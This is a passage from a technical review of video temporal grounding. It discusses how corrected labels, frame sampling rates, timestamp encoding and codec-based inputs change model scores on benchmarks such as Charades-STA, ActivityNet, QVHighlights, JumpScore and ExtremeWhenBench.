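By R1@0.5, VideoChat-R1 drops from first of the nine models to last, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from seventh to first. On the original queries, small open models appeared to be two or three times as good at this task as the best commercial ones.

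Every fall of more than half a point in the table starts from an asterisked score, taken from the model's own paper, where its developers chose the prompt, the frame rate and sometimes the training data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mIoU seems to drop by more than four points, but in the *TimeLens* tests its R1 is almost the same on both versions at 0.3 (59.4% and 59.7%), at 0.5 and at 0.7 (18.1% and 16.6%). Since mIoU is the average of R1 over all thresholds, its true mIoU on the original queries was probably near 40%, and its performance barely changed. Different test conditions can hardly explain VideoChat-R1's fall from 71.7% to 30.8%, however. That model was trained on a single kind of footage, and its score most likely fell because it had learned the original annotators' habits, as the specialised models that Otani and colleagues tested seem to have done.

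The commercial models rose for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues found that adding two seconds to both ends of GPT-6 Luna's answers nearly doubled its score on the original Charades-STA segments, which suggests that those segments include extra time around the events. A model that marked only the event itself would then fail the stricter thresholds, however well it understood the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's R1@0.7 rose from 8.8% to 34.0% when it was scored against tight reference segments.

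The team changed the queries along with the times. Clearer queries are easier to answer, so part of any rise in scores may come from the wording. The wording can't explain all of the rise on Charades-STA, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given the same clearer queries and gained nothing. It may explain more on ActivityNet, since every model that the team ran on both versions improved there, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B (20.8% to 31.0% at R1@0.5) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (34.7% to 57.5%). Scores changed least on QVHighlights, where Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about seven points at R1@0.5 and TimeLens-7B lost one.

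VUE-TR, a test set from another group with its own human annotations, gives a partial check. On its videos of up to 200 seconds, TimeLens-7B had a mean IoU of 45.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 41.6%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 36.0% and GPT-4o at 34.5%. Gemini again beats Qwen, the general open model, but GPT-4o doesn't. TimeLens, the small specialist, beats Gemini, the reverse of their order on corrected Charades-STA. The audit therefore shows that the old ranking was wrong, but it is weaker evidence for any particular new one.

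### Repeated events and familiar positions

Li, Di and colleagues (2025) present UniTime, a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that they trained for grounding, in *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Without any training on the test datasets, UniTime beat the best earlier results at R1@0.5 on four benchmarks, by between 4 and 17 points. On ActivityNet Captions it scored 22.8%, about level with the previous best of 23.0%.

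Li and colleagues traced most of the failures to the labels. ActivityNet's annotators described each video as a sequence of events in order, and when an event happened again later, they often marked only one occurrence. One failed query is "A man starts break dancing on the floor", which he does more than once. If the reference covers seconds 20 to 35 and the model picks the same man dancing from 80 to 95, the answer is right but the IoU is zero. Other references were simply wrong. Li and colleagues give examples but no count, and they had a reason to blame the labels because they were explaining their own model's weakest result. But the *TimeLens* annotators, who rewrote queries that could match more than one event, changed the wording of 70% of the ActivityNet queries they examined.

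Events in Charades-STA bunch near the start or end of the video. Li and colleagues also tested whether models benefit from this pattern by cutting new clips from the same videos, so that the event landed at a random position, and running the models again.

| Model | R1@0.5, usual positions | R1@0.5, random positions |
|---|---|---|
| UniTime, trained on Charades-STA | 73.4% | 63.1% |
| Mr. BLIP | 70.1% | 51.3% |
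| TimeSuite | 48.7% | 37.0% |
| VTimeLLM | 28.5% | 14.7% |

Some loss is unsurprising for models trained on Charades-STA, but harder to explain for TimeSuite, whose score here is about the same as its zero-shot score, and VTimeLLM, which lost half its hits. Perhaps their other training data has the same bias towards the start and end of videos, or the cuts removed context that the models were using. Either way, zero-shot scores can also be inflated this way. The corrected Charades-STA uses nearly the same videos, so some of the bias probably remains after the audit. QVHighlights doesn't have this bias.

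Faulty labels also get into training. The full version of UniTime was trained partly on ActivityNet Captions, and *EventCoT* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2026) still used it to train a model that picks out relevant events before it answers. *TimeLens* found even more errors in the usual training collections than in the test sets. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new queries and times for about 20,000 training videos, then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B once on the old labels and once on the new ones. On corrected Charades-STA, the model's R1@0.5 was 53.9% with the new labels and 30.4% with the old ones, which was below its 37.8% before either training run.

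### Scores on the corrected test sets

Early video models improved on the original Charades-STA queries, from 7.7% at R1@0.5 for Video-ChatGPT to 30% for TimeChat and 34% for VTimeLLM. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 27.9% on the original queries and 44.5% on the corrected ones, and later models have scored higher.

The next table gives R1@0.5, R1@0.7 and mIoU, in that order and in percent, on the three corrected sets. TimeLens2-4B is a specialist model that Zhu and colleagues built from the general model Qwen3-VL-4B and released in July 2026.

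| Model | Charades-STA | ActivityNet | QVHighlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5 / 23.5 / 41.8 | 41.4 / 25.8 / 40.4 | 54.8 / 38.5 / 52.1 |
| GPT-5 | 42.0 / 22.0 / 40.5 | 44.9 / 30.4 / 42.9 | 60.4 / 46.4 / 56.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1 / 34.0 / 52.8 | 64.2 / 47.1 / 58.1 | 75.9 / 61.1 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.8 / 24.5 / 47.8 | 57.5 / 39.3 / 52.2 | 70.2 / 54.5 / 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.8 / 28.7 / 49.4 | 54.8 / 37.6 / 50.7 | 66.4 / 51.1 / 62.3 |
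| TimeLens2-4B | 66.6 / 37.5 / 57.7 | 65.5 / 47.2 / 59.0 | 75.2 / 60.0 / 69.3 |

The models didn't all get the same input. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received at most one frame per second, and the GPT models saw longer videos as tiles of four small frames. Gemini's videos had no sound, to match the muted videos the annotators watched. Zhu and colleagues gave TimeLens2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B four frames per second. They also tested TimeLens-8B, which scored one to three mIoU points higher under their richer settings than in the original paper, a rough indication of the effect of the extra input. A difference of that size is enough to make Gemini 2.5 Pro and TimeLens2-4B effectively tied on ActivityNet and QVHighlights, but is far too small to explain why GPT-5 trails both by at least 12 points on every benchmark.

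Most events in these datasets are distinct activities that fill a good part of a short video, and the best models locate them well. On QVHighlights, where the videos last two and a half minutes, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts an interval with an IoU above 0.5 for three queries in four. QVHighlights has the longest videos of the three datasets, but every model in the table scores highest on it. Charades-STA has 30-second videos, but all six models score lowest on it at the strict threshold. Its events average eight seconds, compared with 25 or more in the other two datasets.

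The fall from R1@0.5 to R1@0.7 shows the effect of event length. On Charades-STA, only about half of the answers that pass 0.5 also pass 0.7 (48% to 56%, depending on the model), compared with 62% to 73% on ActivityNet and 70% to 81% on QVHighlights. The better models keep a slightly larger share, but the test set matters more than the model. If a predicted segment has the right length, R1@0.7 allows a shift of 1.4 seconds for an eight-second event and more than four seconds for a 25-second one. Errors of a second or two are common enough that about half of the Charades-STA answers that pass 0.5 fail 0.7, but they do little harm on the other benchmarks. A model that finds the right part of a 30-second video two times in three gets the start and end of an eight-second event nearly right only about one time in three.

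The share of the video that the event fills also matters. Zhu and colleagues tested a fourth dataset, Ego4D-NLQ, which consists of footage from head-worn cameras with queries about things the wearer did or saw. Its events last 10.7 seconds on average, slightly longer than those of Charades-STA, but its videos run to about 500 seconds, compared with about half a minute for Charades-STA. TimeLens2-4B had an mIoU of 57.7% on Charades-STA and 18.6% on Ego4D-NLQ. The footage and the style of query also differ, so the longer search doesn't explain the whole gap.

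### What TimeLens2's training adds

TimeLens2 comes in three sizes, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues tested them on seven benchmarks: the three corrected sets, Ego4D-NLQ and three others that include long videos. The 4B model's mIoU averaged 47.7% across the seven, 7.5 points above Qwen3.5-397B, a general model with about a hundred times as many parameters. The 4B model also scored higher on each benchmark.

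Much of the work went into the labels. Zhu and colleagues collected about 35,000 YouTube videos, from under a minute to over an hour long, and used a chain of other models to label them:

1. Qwen3-VL-235B described each video as a whole and in clips of 20 to 60 seconds.
2. Kimi K2.5, another open model, wrote queries from the descriptions and listed the clips that seemed to match each one.
3. Qwen3-VL-30B and TimeLens-8B separately watched those clips and marked where the event began and ended.
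4. Software kept a label only if the two sets of times had an IoU above 0.9, then discarded any clip that an embedding model rated a poor match for its query.
5. Qwen3-VL-235B looked again at the three seconds on either side of each boundary and moved it if necessary.

Qwen3-VL-30B first labelled 735,000 queries. Filtering for agreement between the two models cut these to 174,000, and filtering for a match with the query cut them to 93,000. Zhu and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-VL-4B on the labels from each stage, and average mIoU rose from 42.0% to 43.4% to 44.1%. Adjusting the label boundaries for the same 93,000 queries raised it to 45.8%, the largest gain of any step. Nearly all of that gain came on the three corrected sets, led by QVHighlights (5.8 points) and ActivityNet (4.3). The score fell by half a point on two of the other benchmarks.

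In the first, supervised stage of training, the model learned to reproduce the labels from whole videos, so it had to find the event among irrelevant footage. Zhu and colleagues also used 27 wordings of the request and 28 answer formats so that the skill wouldn't depend on one way of asking. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model gave eight answers to each prompt, and prompts it had done badly on came up more often. The reward combined IoU with the distance-based measure that gives some credit to a near miss.

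| Qwen3-VL-4B after | Average mIoU, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| no further training | 34.7% |
| supervised training on 5% of the new labels | 42.8% |
| supervised training on all the new labels | 45.8% |
| the same, plus two older training sets | 46.4% |
| reinforcement learning with the IoU reward | 47.0% |
| reinforcement learning with IoU and distance rewards | 47.7% |

More than 60% of the total gain came from the first 5% of the data, about 4,700 queries. That seems too few to teach a model to recognise new kinds of event, so Qwen3-VL-4B probably could already recognise most of the events and learned from the training how to search a long video and settle on an answer. The largest improvements were on long videos. Reinforcement learning, which gets most of the attention in this field, added only 1.3 points here. It can add far more when the starting model lacks good supervised training,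 as *TimeLens* found with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

There is less sign that training made the boundaries more precise. On corrected Charades-STA, 53% of Qwen3-VL-4B's hits at R1@0.5 also passed the 0.7 threshold, compared with 56% for TimeLens2-4B. The share rose from 69% to 72% on ActivityNet and from 77% to 80% on QVHighlights. So the trained model finds many more events but places their boundaries only slightly better. The newly found events may be harder, which would hide some improvement. The training labels may also limit precision, because the two labelling models marked times in whole seconds.

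Size made little difference within the family. The 8B model averaged 48.0%, 0.3 points above the 4B. It gained more over its base model (18.1 points against 13.0) because Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower than Qwen3-VL-4B in the same tests (29.9% against 34.7%). To check for leaks, Zhu and colleagues compared the YouTube identifiers of their training videos with those of the test sets and found none in common. The check doesn't cover Charades-STA, Ego4D or most of a third benchmark, which use other identifiers, and part of the training data came from Ego4D-NLQ's own training split. These caveats don't undermine the main result that a small model with good time labels can beat general models many times its size, but that result holds for tests that supply plenty of frames, which the next benchmark doesn't.

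### The newest general models

*OmniCompass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models in October 2026. The newest general models were GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro. The grounding part has 820 videos with one query each. Annotators marked tight segments, and a lead expert checked them. The videos run from 30 seconds to 88 minutes and average about six minutes. The average event fills only 4.6% of its video, compared with about a quarter in Charades-STA. Every model received a fixed number of frames, each preceded by its timestamp, and no sound. The table also gives each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same videos.

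| Model | Frames | R1@0.5 | mIoU | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64 | 33.8% | 32.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 30.0% | 30.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64 | 29.3% | 30.7% | 72.4% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 64 | 27.9% | 29.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64 | 27.0% | 28.5% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 25.2% | 27.2% | 69.5% |
| TimeLens2-8B | 32 | 20.7% | 20.8% | 59.5% |
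| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32 | 13.2% | 16.3% | 59.9% |

The best of these models finds the right interval for only a third of the queries, although it answers almost three quarters of the questions. The newest models also have similar scores. GPT-6 Astra scores about five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at R1@0.5 with the same number of frames, while Qwen3.8-Max is only about two points ahead of Qwen3-VL-235B, a 2025 model. With 820 queries, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

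TimeLens2-8B looks much weaker here than in Zhu and colleagues' own tests. Liu and colleagues gave it 32 frames, as they did all the smaller models, which leaves about 11 seconds between frames in a six-minute video. It still beats Qwen3-VL-8B with the same 32 frames, but by only 4.5 points of mIoU, a quarter of the average gain that Zhu and colleagues measured. The older TimeLens-8B did slightly better than TimeLens2-8B, at 21.4%. A specialist model trained on two frames per second seems to lose much of its advantage when the frames are this sparse. The comparison with the large models is also unfair, since they had at least 50% more frames. Among models with 32 frames, TimeLens2-8B is level with Qwen3.8-27B, which is over three times its size.

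Qwen3.5-397B also does better here than in Meng and colleagues' test, where its evidence intervals had a mean IoU of only 3.1%, far below the older Qwen3-VL-235B. Here the two are almost equal, at 28.6% and 28.5%, and they are also close in Zhu and colleagues' results. The difference may come from how the model was given the time of each frame. When Liu and colleagues left out the written times, Qwen3.5-397B's grounding score fell by 18 points, to about 5%. A similar problem in Meng and colleagues' set-up would be enough to explain the low score there, but nobody has tested that.

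Sound can help a great deal when the query depends on it. For 240 of the videos, all from films, television and news, Liu and colleagues wrote a second set of queries that need the soundtrack as well as the picture. These events are even shorter relative to the video, averaging 1.7% of its length, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash reached an IoU of 0.5 on 46.9% of them, well above its score on the silent queries. Without the sound, its score on this set was 29 points lower on the study's main grounding measure, which gives credit only when the model gets the same event right from two versions of the query. A spoken line or a sudden noise may mark a moment more precisely than the picture does. Few other models can use this cue. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 15.1% with sound, and none of the ten open models scored above 4% on the two-version measure.

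The strongest pattern in the silent results is that models do better on events that fill more of the video. Liu and colleagues sorted the queries into four groups by the share of the video that the event fills, and all ten models they compared this way improved with each step up in share. On the two-version measure, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 7.9% in the group with the smallest shares and 43.1% in the group with the largest. Not all of that gap comes from failing to find short events, because IoU also penalises them more heavily, as Liu and colleagues point out. With 64 frames, a six-minute video gets one frame about every five and a half seconds, so an event shorter than that may not appear in any frame.

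## What the model is shown: frame sampling and timestamps

A model is not shown what happens between two sampled frames, so the gap between them limits how accurately it can time an event, however well it recognises what is in the frames.

### What falls between two frames

If software spreads *N* frames evenly over a video of *T* seconds, the gap between frames is *D* = *T*/*N*. An event of length *g* can begin anywhere in a gap, so the wait from its start to the next frame is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *D* seconds. A frame catches the event if the wait is shorter than the event, which gives

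P(at least one frame shows the event) = min(1, *g*/*D*).

With 100 frames over five minutes, the interval between frames, *D*, is 3 seconds. A one-second event appears in a frame one time in three, a two-second event two times in three, and an event of three seconds or more always appears. Catching every one-second event in those five minutes takes 300 frames, or one per second, which is Gemini's default rate.

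Sampled frames can show that an event happened without showing exactly when it started or ended. If the frame at 12 seconds shows a man standing and the frame at 15 seconds shows him dancing, he started dancing somewhere in those three seconds, but the frames don't show when. With frames *D* seconds apart, a model that reports the time of the first frame with dancing is late by *D*/2 on average and by as much as *D*, while a model that reports the midpoint between the two frames is off by *D*/4 on average and by at most *D*/2.

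This choice matters even for an eight-second event, the average length in Charades-STA. With frames three seconds apart, two or three of them fall inside the event. Suppose a model answers with the times of the first and last of these frames. Two times out of three its answer spans six seconds, for an IoU of 0.75, and otherwise it spans three seconds, for an IoU of 0.375. The average IoU is 0.625, or 1 − *D*/*g*, where *D* is the gap between frames and *g* is the length of the event. This formula holds for any event at least as long as the gap. If the model adds half a gap at each end, its IoU never falls below 0.75. On such events, two models with the same frames and equally good recognition could therefore score 67% and 100% at R1@0.5.

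Adding half a gap at each end of a one-second event gives a three-second answer, with an IoU of only 0.33. To do better, the model has to estimate how long such an action takes. If it assumes one second, the event must lie between one second before and one second after the frame that caught it. Answering with that two-second window gives an IoU of exactly 0.5 wherever the event fell within it, which counts as a hit on some benchmarks and a miss under the stricter rule in *TimeLens*.

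The formulas treat an event as lost if no sampled frame captures it. This is too pessimistic for events that leave a visible change, such as switching on a light, though not for events that leave none, such as a sneeze.

### What GPT and Gemini receive in published tests

Researchers testing a GPT model choose how many frames to send, often under a request limit or a budget, while Gemini usually gets the video at its default frame rate. Two benchmarks show how much the resulting inputs can differ. *LongEgoRefer* (Kato, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses head-worn camera recordings that average 45 minutes. *A Multi-Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Video Grounding in VLMs* (Otsubo, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) uses short clips from five specialised fields, including surgery and sport. The table compares their inputs with those in two tests from earlier sections.

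| Test | Gemini receives | GPT receives | Gap between GPT's frames | Times in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TimeLens* | 1 frame per second, no sound | 1 frame per second with written times; four frames per image in videos over 80 s | 1 to 1.6 s | Gemini: minutes and seconds; GPT: seconds |
| Song and colleagues | 1 frame per second, with sound | 100 low-detail frames | about 1 s | Decimal seconds |
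| Otsubo and colleagues | The video file, unprocessed | 1 frame per second up to 120 frames, or up to 32 for GPT-5.4 and later | 1 s, or about 1.5 s with 32 frames | Gemini: minutes and seconds; GPT: frame numbers |
| Kato and colleagues | 1 frame per second | Up to 500 frames | 5.4 s | Minutes and seconds |

The 2×2 frame grids in *TimeLens* probably don't explain much of GPT's deficit, though they seem like a serious handicap. Each frame gets a quarter of an image, and one label lists all four times, so the model has to match grid positions to times. But GPT-5 trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 19 points at R1@0.5 on Charades-STA, where videos average 30 seconds and it mostly received separate frames. It trailed by only 15.5 points on QVHighlights, where videos last 150 seconds and it received grids.

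Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT models almost the same number of frames, so frame count was not the main difference between their inputs. Gemini received the whole video, which averaged about 26,700 visual tokens, or about 103 frames at 258 tokens each. The GPT models received 100 frames, shrunk to 512 × 512 pixels and 85 tokens each, without sound. The shared prompt gave only the video's total duration. Unless the frames were labeled with their times, a GPT model had to work out that frame 37 of 100 in a 110-second video falls at about 41 seconds, whereas Gemini's software supplies a timestamp for every second.

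In this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an mIoU of 30.2% and GPT-5 reached 23.7%, but these scores aren't enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the models. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B reached 37.1% with the same 100 frames at their original resolution, so 100 frames were enough to do better than either.

Newer models can look worse than they are when their price limits how many frames they are given. Otsubo and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 up to 120 frames but limited GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to 32 because of their price. On surgery videos, which average 79 seconds, the newer models saw a frame about every 2.5 seconds, while GPT-5.1 saw one every second. GPT-6 Astra still reached an IoU of 0.3 on 47.7% of the surgery queries, against 22.7% for GPT-5.1, and also led in the other four fields. The real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

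Answer formats also differ. Google's documentation recommends minutes and seconds for Gemini, and both *TimeLens* and Otsubo and colleagues followed it. Rounding to whole seconds loses little accuracy when the frames are a second apart and the reference times are also whole seconds, as in the corrected test sets. It would lose more on one-second events with references in tenths of a second. Frame numbers are even coarser when frames are sparse. For example, a GPT model given 32 frames of a 79-second surgery video can only answer in steps of about 2.5 seconds.

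### Telling the model when each frame was taken

A model also has to connect each frame with a time. *TimeLens* compared several ways of supplying that time, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model and testing after reinforcement learning.

Qwen2.5-VL's own method conveys time without writing it as a number. It uses the position codes that a language model attaches to every token to keep track of order, and sets part of each visual token's code according to when the frame was taken. A second method draws the time on the frame, here in red 40-point type in the bottom left corner. The remaining methods give the time as text, either in one sentence at the start of the prompt that lists all the sampled times, or as a short label such as "10.2 seconds" directly before each frame. The team also tried plain frame numbers in place of times.

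| How the model gets the time (R1@0.5, corrected test sets) | Charades-STA | ActivityNet | QVHighlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position codes only | 32.0% | 31.0% | 51.5% |
| Frame number drawn on each frame | 48.0% | 34.0% | 43.6% |
| Time drawn on each frame | 50.7% | 42.2% | 58.3% |
| All times listed once in the prompt | 49.4% | 35.5% | 45.8% |
| Frame number as text before each frame | 51.6% | 39.1% | 52.1% |
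| Time as text before each frame | 53.9% | 46.3% | 62.2% |

Writing the time as text before each frame scored highest on all three sets. Listing the same times at the start of the prompt scored 4.5 points lower on Charades-STA and 16.4 points lower on QVHighlights, where the videos are five times as long. With a list, the model has to count frames to match them to times, which presumably gets harder as the number of frames grows. Using frame numbers instead of written times also lowered scores more on QVHighlights, by 10.1 points compared with 2.3 on Charades-STA. Drawing the time on each frame scored within about four points of the best method on all three sets.

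The result for position codes deserves less trust than the others. All twelve scores in that row, four measures on each of three test sets, are identical to those the same paper reports for Time-R1-7B, which another team trained on different data. If the row is Time-R1, its scores reflect both the encoding and the training labels. Training the same base model on new labels instead of old ones changed its score on Charades-STA by more than 20 points. Position codes may well be worse than text, but the 22-point gap on Charades-STA doesn't measure by how much.

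Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbouring frames in pairs, and labels would have broken up the pairs. The team therefore paired each frame with a copy of itself, and halved the sampling rate from two frames per second to one to keep the amount of computation equal. The labelled version won with half as many different frames, which makes its result more convincing.

Text labels don't help every model, though. They halved the score of an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B in Huang and colleagues' test, whereas Qwen3.5-397B did far worse without them in Liu and colleagues' test. The *TimeLens* team says it compared the methods only after training because encoding and training interact. A model seems to need the kind of time information it was trained with, and outsiders can't know what that is for GPT.

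### When extra frames help

More frames should help while the gap between them is large compared with the event, and then stop helping. A sweep by Song and colleagues fits this. They varied the number of frames given to their own model, EventCoT, on videos of about two minutes, after a shortened training run. Its mIoU was 47.5% with 50 frames, 50.4% with 100, 49.8% with 200 and 51.4% with 300. The videos come from ActivityNet, where events average 37 seconds. By the formula 1 − *D*/*g*, where *D* is the gap and *g* is the event's length, even a two-second gap allows an average IoU of about 0.95, so the remaining errors have other causes.

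Kato and colleagues ran the other sweep, with GPT-5 on 45-minute videos. Their 1,498 queries average 63.5 words, and each describes an object that the camera wearer handles at one point in the recording. The object is visible for only 1.3% of the video, or about 35 seconds. With 500 frames, the most that OpenAI's interface allowed, GPT-5 reached an IoU of 0.5 on 12.55% of queries. With 64 frames, it did so on 3.60%. The gap between frames grew from 5.4 seconds to 42, longer than the typical event, so about one event in six would fall between frames and the others would appear in a single frame. Cutting GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum while keeping 500 frames lowered the score less, to 8.7%.

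Even at 500 frames, sampling doesn't explain GPT-5's low scores here. Every event in the benchmark lasts at least ten seconds, so in a video of average length at least one frame must show it, and the formula allows an average IoU of about 0.85 on a 35-second event. GPT-5 still missed the 0.5 threshold on 87% of queries. On 63%, its answer didn't reach an IoU of 0.1, which suggests that it was mostly choosing the wrong part of the video.

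Comparisons between models on this benchmark also suggest that more frames do not ensure accurate grounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro received one frame per second, about five times as many as GPT-5, and reached the 0.5 threshold on only 8.68% of queries. The open models received at most 128 frames, and the best of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 1.07%. GPT-5 scored more than three times that with 64 frames, so the frame limit alone does not explain the open models' low scores. Denser sampling may help Gemini on the longest recordings. On videos of over an hour, it scored 7.3% to GPT-5's 7.0% on a measure that also requires finding the object within the picture, but on videos of 20 to 40 minutes it scored 5.5% to GPT-5's 9.5%. Kato and colleagues attribute Gemini's result on the longest videos to its steady frame rate, but a lead this small is weak evidence, and Gemini did worst of all on videos of 40 to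 60 minutes.

### Taking pieces from more frames

Whole frames are an inefficient way to cover time, because most of a frame repeats the one before it. A codec, the software that compresses video, avoids this repetition by storing an occasional frame complete and recording only what has moved or otherwise changed in the frames between. Sudden movement therefore takes more bytes than a stretch where little happens. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (An, Xie et al., 2026) uses the codec's information to choose which parts of a video to show an open 8-billion-parameter model.

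Their software works in three steps:

1. It adds up the bytes that the codec spent on predicted frames in each short stretch of the video. It leaves out the complete frames, whose size reflects how detailed the picture is and not how much has changed.
2. It cuts the video into groups. A group ends once its bytes reach a quota, which is the total for the video divided by the intended number of groups, and the software then moves the cut to a quiet moment nearby. Busy stretches therefore get short groups and calm ones long groups, within a minimum and maximum length.
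3. From each group it keeps one complete frame. From the other frames it keeps only the small blocks with the most movement and change, and packs these into composite images. A cap on repeated blocks from the same frame stops one busy instant from filling the whole composite.

Each block keeps a code for its original time and position. For the same number of tokens, the model receives fragments of many more frames than it would with ordinary sampling.

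The next table compares the two kinds of input for the same model and budget, with ordinary frames on the left of each pair. An and colleagues don't name the metric for these scores, but it appears to be mIoU on the corrected test sets, since their figures for Qwen3-VL-8B match those in *TimeLens* to the decimal.

| Budget, in frames | Charades-STA | ActivityNet | QVHighlights |
|---|---|---|---|
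| 4 | 17.4 / 42.4 | 12.0 / 23.1 | 12.3 / 27.7 |
| 8 | 37.1 / 48.2 | 18.5 / 31.8 | 23.3 / 40.4 |
| 16 | 48.1 / 51.0 | 28.1 / 40.6 | 24.9 / 51.5 |
| 32 | 53.1 / 49.9 | 39.9 / 47.5 | 53.2 / 59.2 |
| 64 | 53.5 / 50.1 | 48.9 / 51.2 | 61.7 / 63.5 |

The codec input helps most when frames are scarce. With only four frames of a Charades-STA video, ordinary sampling leaves gaps of about seven seconds, nearly as long as the average event, and the codec input more than doubles the score. The advantage shrinks as the gaps get shorter. At 32 frames on the same dataset, about one per second for a 30-second video, the codec input lowers the score because the model gains little from seeing more moments and does better with complete pictures.

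Averaged over all the budgets, the gain on these three sets is 9.7 points, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 points on three long-video question-answering benchmarks. Questions about what happened often need only a few well-spread frames, so choosing evidence carefully matters much more for locating when it happened. The codec input did worse than ordinary frames on questions about motion, such as an object's path, which probably need an unbroken view of the object.

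### JumpScore and the limits of its scoring

An and colleagues also built a test in which the gaps between frames should matter more than anything else. JumpScore has 189 videos of people skipping rope, mostly 30 to 90 seconds long. The model must list the start time of every jump, defined as the moment when the rope is behind the legs. The median jump takes about 0.4 seconds. A predicted time counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance of a true start that hasn't been matched to another prediction. The score is the average precision over tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, which is higher when the list includes more of the true jumps and fewer false ones.

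LLaVA-OneVision-2 scored 74.9% with codec input and a budget of 128 frames, against 45.4% with 128 ordinary frames. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.1%. Averaged over budgets from 4 to 128 frames, the codec input gained 17.3 points. (The paper's abstract gives 9.7 as the gain on JumpScore, but that is the average for the other three sets.)

A model needs at least two frames per jump to follow individual jumps of 0.4 seconds, or 300 frames for a one-minute clip. With 128 ordinary frames, it has fewer than half that many. With four frames, the model can't see the jumps, yet it scored 32.5%, more than Qwen3-VL-8B's main result. It can only have got that score by guessing a plausible rhythm.

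The tolerances make that possible. If someone jumps every 0.4 seconds, no moment is more than 0.2 seconds from the start of a jump. A list of evenly spaced times at the right tempo therefore matches every jump at the tolerances of 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, wherever in the cycle the times fall. At 0.1 seconds, it succeeds about half the time. For a perfectly steady jumper, the average over the three tolerances is about 83%, higher than the best score on the benchmark.

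An and colleagues write that the metric penalises evenly spaced lists, but it does so only when the spacing is wrong. The 74.9% score is good evidence that codec input lets a model pick up the tempo of the jumping and when it starts and stops, which ordinary frames at the same budget mostly don't allow. It is weaker evidence that the model locates each jump, and the score at 0.1 seconds alone would test that better.

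## Finding a short event in a long video

To time an event in an hour-long video, a model has to find the part where it happens and then locate the start and end within that part. Scores on 30-second clips barely measure the search, because in a clip that short almost any guess lands near the event. In *Natural-Language Temporal Grounding in Hour-Long Videos is a Search Problem*, Seo and Kim (2026) introduce ExtremeWhenBench, a benchmark that separates the two tasks. It has 2,273 questions about 194 videos, which average 75.7 minutes and run up to nine hours. The median event lasts nine seconds, close to the 7.1 seconds they give for Charades-STA, so a model must find events of similar length in about 150 times as much video.

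The benchmark's data card, *extreme when bench*, includes a question about when the Joker adjusts a clown mask with gloved hands. The reference segment is 2,372 to 2,376 seconds in a 94-minute video of an awards ceremony. An answer of 2,370 to 2,377 is a boundary error and still gets an IoU of 0.57, while an answer of 3,100 to 3,104 is a search error and gets zero.

### How the questions came about

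Language models did nearly all the work of building the benchmark, at a cost of about $200:

1. Qwen3-VL-8B described one frame per second of each video.
2. GPT-5 mini read the descriptions and grouped them into events with rough times.
3. GPT-5.1 looked at 64 frames from each event and the five seconds on either side of it. It rejected 3.3% of the events and corrected the times of 20.6% of those it kept.
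4. GPT-5 mini removed events that matched another event in the same video on at least three points, such as the person, the action and the setting. This reduced 41,139 events to 37,599.
5. GPT-5 mini wrote a question of 8 to 18 words about each event, adding phrases such as "the first time" where several moments might fit.
6. GPT-5 mini discarded weak questions and events longer than 25 seconds, which left 7,188. GPT-5.4 then looked at frames and scored each question on whether the marked interval answered it, whether another moment in those frames answered it equally well, and whether it took more than one still frame to solve. The best 2,375 went through.
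7. Seo and Kim ran a retrieval model, CLIP, on every question. They inspected the 164 questions whose event fell outside CLIP's ten best guesses and dropped 102 of them.

People therefore checked only 164 questions, and most of those were faulty. The other questions had not been flagged and are surely better on average, but nobody has measured how much better.

The check for other moments that fit a question also has a gap, because GPT-5.4 received only frames from around neighbouring events, not the whole video. One question asks when a drummer plays a full kit under blue and purple lights, and the reference answer is 19 to 23 seconds into an 84-minute concert. But the data card's summary of another event, 40 minutes in, mentions close-ups of a drummer under blue lighting. A model that chose that event would score zero for a fairly reasonable answer.

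All the events last between 3 and 25 seconds, so the benchmark contains no brief events.

### Scores on short and hour-long videos

The table gives mIoU in percent. Seo and Kim ran the open language models with several frame counts, and the table gives the best result.

| Model | Input for the long videos | Charades-STA | ExtremeWhenBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,048 frames | 57.9 | 11.0 |
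| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini's automatic sampling | 46.6 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,024 frames | 30.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 frames | 29.9 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 128 frames | 35.9 | 0.3 |
| CLIP | 1 frame per second | 33.2 | 26.9 |

CLIP is a 2021 model that rates how well a text fits a single image. It does not generate text or model time. Seo and Kim used it to rate every sampled frame against the question, then applied a simple threshold rule to turn the peak into an interval of 4 to 60 seconds. This method ranked in the middle on Charades-STA, 25 points behind Qwen3.5-9B, but on the hour-long videos it scored more than twice as high as any of the language models.

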